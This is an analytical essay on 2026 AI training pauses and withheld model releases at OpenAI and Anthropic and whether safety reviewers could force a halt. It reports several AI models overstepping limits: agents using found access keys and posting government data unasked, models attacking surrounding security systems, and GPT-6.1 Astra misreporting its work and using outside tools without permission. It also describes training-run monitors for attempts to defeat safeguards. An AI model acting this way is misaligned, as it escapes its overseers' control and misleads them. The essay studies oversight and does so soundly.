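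No model had a Critical rating in July, so the framework's rule about safeguards during development didn't yet apply. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it paused training because it needed time to meet its own standards for monitoring, alignment and security, and it cited no clause requiring the pause.

The framework did apply to Astra. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from internal tests and expert assessments that the model might be Critical. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

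Later tests left less doubt about Astra's hacking ability. OpenAI gave the model 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in browser software, and while working on them it found and used two previously unknown ones. In another test, it built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a file.

OpenAI didn't say who had ordered any of these halts. Altman defended them publicly, saying the company would act if models' abilities advanced faster than its safety work. The government didn't order them. A White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay.

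On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and said in the same post that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. Astra refused 91.5% of test requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model involved in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack the surrounding security systems when given very hard tasks. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did.

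GPT-6 Astra went on general release on 3 September (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026), 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI initially restricted the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. It had also deactivated an unreleased model that played a key part in the Hugging Face break-in, according to Fortune (2026).

The main dispute is over whether the safeguards were adequate. Some outsiders asked how anyone could verify this without taking OpenAI's word for it. Others suspected marketing, or worried that laboratories would start using safety as an excuse for training runs that were going badly. 刘 (2026) reports both doubts in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a Chinese business report. 刘 also notes that investors were disappointed with OpenAI's growth at the time, and asks whether a company under that pressure would delay training for risks it can't fully measure.

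OpenAI said the pause caused great expense and delayed its research, and estimated that the new monitoring used extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored work used. This is the company's own account, but a pure publicity exercise wouldn't need to slow down its researchers. The restart is harder to assess because OpenAI didn't say how much evidence of alignment it had required or who had judged it sufficient. The largest run was waiting for more of that evidence on 18 August and was under way ten days later, by which time OpenAI said new requirements were in place.

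### The September training pause

On Friday 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways over the summer while searching US government websites. A few hours later it stopped training its latest models. This was the company's second halt in three months, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), which mentions no rule that required the halt.

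OpenAI's review had found two notable incidents. In one, agents found developers' access keys on a Department of Education site and used them to get data, all of which turned out to be public. In the other, agents collected public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet, which nobody had asked them to do. Transluce, one of the outside evaluators that later joined OpenAI's embedded assessments, said agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had also tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website. OpenAI didn't confirm this.

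Again, OpenAI announced the pause without naming who ordered it. It said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again as new problems appeared. That condition depends on how confident OpenAI's own staff feel, so a reviewer who thought training had resumed too early would have no agreed standard to point to, such as the stopping boundaries that a clinical trial committee can check against the data.

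It is also unclear how much the company gave up. Two weeks earlier, Altman had told staff that OpenAI might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. At about the same time, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because Astra was using so much of its computing power. A company short of computing power loses less by pausing training, since it can use some of the idle machines to serve customers. There is no evidence that this was the motive, and the incidents were a sufficient reason to stop. But a pause during a shortage is weaker evidence of restraint than a pause when the company has computing power to spare.

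### GPT-6.1 Astra

The following Monday, 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The launch had been days or weeks away, according to the Wall Street Journal report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026).

This decision doesn't fit the Preparedness Framework neatly, because the framework sorts models by how dangerous their capabilities are, and the faults OpenAI described were in the model's behaviour. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" but didn't specify what the bar was. OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o update to block launches over bad behaviour fits the decision better.

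Researchers testing the model had found that it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to go ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. Beaumont (2026) explains in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that this happened partly because the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, an improvement that OpenAI had to weigh against the unauthorised behaviour.

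The researchers raised the concerns and Jain explained the outcome, but OpenAI didn't say who made the final decision. Its rules give that decision to the chief executive or a delegate. If Altman delegated it to Jain, a reviewer stopped this launch, though Altman could presumably have taken the decision back. Altman may instead have made the decision himself on Jain's advice, in which case the launch shows only that he followed a reviewer's advice, not that a reviewer had the power to stop it.

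### Delayed or cancelled

News organisations disagreed about what OpenAI had done. Beaumont, writing for the Associated Press, called it a delay, while Zeff wrote that the company was scrapping the release. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* and Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, both report that OpenAI decided not to release the model, and neither summary mentions a later date.

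GPT-6.1 Astra is better described as cancelled than delayed, since Zeff reports that OpenAI planned to work on making future models safer instead of repairing this one. For customers, however, the effect was a delay. They had been due to get a better model in October, and they got GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation.

OpenAI released a model called GPT-6.1 Terra. On 26 October it published the model's system card, a developer's report on safety tests, as *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Terra's number is similar to the withheld model's, but that doesn't show that Terra was the same model under a new name. The card's title links Terra to the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

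More is known about outside testing of the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio, an organisation that assesses biological risks, received access on 26 October and sent preliminary findings four days later. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening when the separate filters around the model were switched off. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all such requests. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so the fault was in one layer of protection and wouldn't necessarily have reached users.

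SecureBio had no veto, and its report came out on 2 December, 15 days after the launch. SecureBio still got the model changed, because it found the fault early and OpenAI was willing to fix it. Supporters of cooperative review hope for results like this, and counting only the launches that reviewers stop would miss them.

GPT-6.2 was at least as capable as GPT-6.1. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports a Critical rating for cybersecurity and High ratings for the other two kinds of dangerous capability. The improvement was supposed to be in its behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a section on a form of deception, but outsiders would need comparable scores for both models, and the pass mark, to know whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 missed.

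Academics mostly welcomed the decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared releasing such a model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that the public information didn't show how likely this model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of Oxford wanted independent oversight of these decisions and warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may not fix the underlying fault. That warning applies to the successor, which OpenAI released seven weeks later.

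Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield was more skeptical of voluntary restraint. He argued that the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change people see, and that governments should set enforceable limits.

### Anthropic's pause in November 2026

Anthropic's halt came without a public emergency. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, when a model learns from enormous amounts of text. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

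No published rule seems to have required either step. Anthropic had promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but dropped this promise in February 2026. In the revised policy, which Axios quotes, Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued.

Amodei did not cite a finding by reviewers. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, which was meant to give the company time to improve security and alignment. The pause on releases would last until the company's filters against misuse improved. Amodei announced both decisions himself, and nothing public suggests that a reviewer forced them.

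*Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (AI Futures Project, December 2026) estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Smaller research projects continued during the delay, so some of the lost time may be recoverable. The extra weeks could still be worth having if Anthropic uses them to secure its systems, a benefit the capabilities forecast doesn't measure.

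Anthropic had also changed its position quickly. In mid-August it was still insisting that it didn't need to slow down because its safety measures were strong enough, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Its reviewers may have learned something in the autumn, or executives may have changed their minds for other reasons. Without a published threshold, outsiders can't tell which happened or what would make Anthropic resume releases.

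### Whether a reviewer could have forced a halt

OpenAI's written rules gave no reviewer below the board the power to stop a launch against Altman's wishes. The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The board's Safety and Security Committee could have halted a release under the agreements with the two attorneys general. The company mentioned neither body in its posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September, but both may have been closely involved, since companies don't usually publish who said what in a meeting.

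OpenAI gave reviewers a limited power to pause research. Under the rule it described on 18 August, automated monitors watch training and testing runs for events such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. If they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they send an urgent alert to the safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

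This rule rightly requires the people who want to continue a run to show that it is safe, as Thiokol's managers normally had to do for launches before Challenger. It also partly answers Robinson's complaint about the training run that continued for hours after an alarm. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a concern, so a pause should now come within about an hour.

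But the pause isn't automatic, and a team that misses the alert can't decide whether to pause. One of the three teams is research, whose own work may be at stake, and OpenAI's description doesn't cover what happens if the teams disagree. The rule also applies to a particular run, not to a launch, so it would not have helped a reviewer who thought GPT-6 Astra needed another month of testing.

Under Anthropic's May 2025 policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether safeguards were sufficient, so the officer might have been able to delay a release by refusing to agree. Whether the officer could do so in November 2026 depends on the revised policy. The question didn't come up publicly because Amodei wanted the pause.

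Altman had also called for a slowdown by September. So the 2026 halts don't show what happens when a reviewer wants to stop and the chief executive doesn't. The India test and the GPT-4o update come closer to that situation, and both went ahead.

### OpenAI puts safety under a research executive

OpenAI reorganised its safety staff shortly before these halts. In July 2026 Mark Chen, its chief research officer, told employees that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety systems for the previous two years, was leaving, and Jain replaced him as interim head. Stan (2026) notes in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead.

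Soon afterwards, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, and that the company described this as streamlining before a public share sale. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. The Next Web notes that both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle biological risks, cybersecurity and other subjects separately, but disagree about whether this still amounts to a Preparedness team.

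The company's August posts can support a fuller case for integration, although they don't discuss the reorganisation. OpenAI now applies its alignment methods at more stages of training, including changes to the rewards a model learns from. It also requires monitoring of every training run that uses tools on models at Sol's level or above. Safety staff need to be involved while researchers design the rewards and the test environments, because they can't do this work by examining a finished model. The monitoring also uses a lot of computing power, and one executive in charge of both groups could quickly settle an argument over it.

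The economists' case for keeping review inside development supports part of this argument, because developers may tell close colleagues more. The merger helped if researchers told Jain's staff about GPT-6.1 Astra's dishonesty sooner because they all worked in the same organisation.

Critics reply that the arrangement gives one executive two jobs that will sometimes conflict. The Next Web adds that no single team now has an overview of catastrophic risk, and that OpenAI made the change only weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The lack of an overview resembles the failure that Srinivasan and colleagues found in teams of AI agents. OpenAI says the leaders for each subject all report to Jain, so she could provide an overview, but only if she has the time and staff to combine their work.

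The conflict is more serious when a reviewer wants to stop a training run than an ordinary product launch. Glaese doesn't run the ChatGPT business, so the safety staff are still outside the product owner's reporting line when they object to a launch. The research organisation is much closer to being the owner of a training run, so the same executive may have to explain why a model is late and appraise the staff who want to delay it further.

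Journalists have described Glaese's work at OpenAI on both safety and research. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (Dupré, 2026) calls her the company's safety lead and quotes her on the August pause, when OpenAI was "very far from everything running back to normal." Less than two weeks later, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) quoted her, as vice-president of research, on how well Astra could find and exploit security flaws.

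### What the withheld release says about reporting lines

Only 80 days after news of the merger, Jain publicly explained why OpenAI was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. This disproves the strongest version of the critics' argument, that safety staff who answer to a research executive can't get a release stopped. The safety staff's concerns reached the people making the decision before the launch.

The announcement doesn't show that the merger made it easier to withhold the model, or even that the merger did no harm. Altman was already asking the industry to slow down, OpenAI had stopped training three days earlier, and its president was about to attend a White House event on AI safety. Under those conditions, a separate safety department would probably have got the same decision. Suppose the chance of withholding the model was 80% if reviewers had real power and 75% if they could only advise. After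 the announcement, someone who had thought the two cases equally likely should raise the probability of real power from 50% to only about 52%.

Since 2025, OpenAI had also promised to treat bad behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, and had built tests for deception and for ignoring restrictions. In April 2025, testers had little more than an impression that GPT-4o was off, whereas in September 2026, researchers could show that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. Better policy and better measurement could explain the different outcomes, even if organisational structure played no part.

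A case in which Altman wanted to launch and Jain refused would be more informative, especially if the model was clearly better than a competitor's and the evidence against it was uncertain.

### Cases that never became public

There are too few of these cases to estimate how often reviewers succeed. Most information about the halted releases comes from the companies that halted them, while accounts of the launches that went wrong come largely from journalists and former employees. That difference alone could make the halts look more orderly than they were.

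Companies also choose when to announce that they have stopped a release. In the autumn of 2026, when politicians and the public were worried about rogue agents, announcing a halt could improve a company's reputation. In a calmer year, the company developing GPT-6.1 Astra might have cancelled the model without revealing that it existed. A run of announcements therefore doesn't prove that halts have become more common.

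Some successful reviews leave no record, such as when a developer drops a feature after talking with a reviewer, or a team doesn't request approval because it expects a refusal. Outside reviewers make some of this visible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes evaluations by Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, and SecureBio's report revealed a fix that customers would never have noticed.

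Failed objections can be just as hard for the public to see. If a reviewer asked for another month before GPT-6 Astra's launch and Altman refused, the public would probably find out only if the model later caused serious harm or the reviewer resigned.
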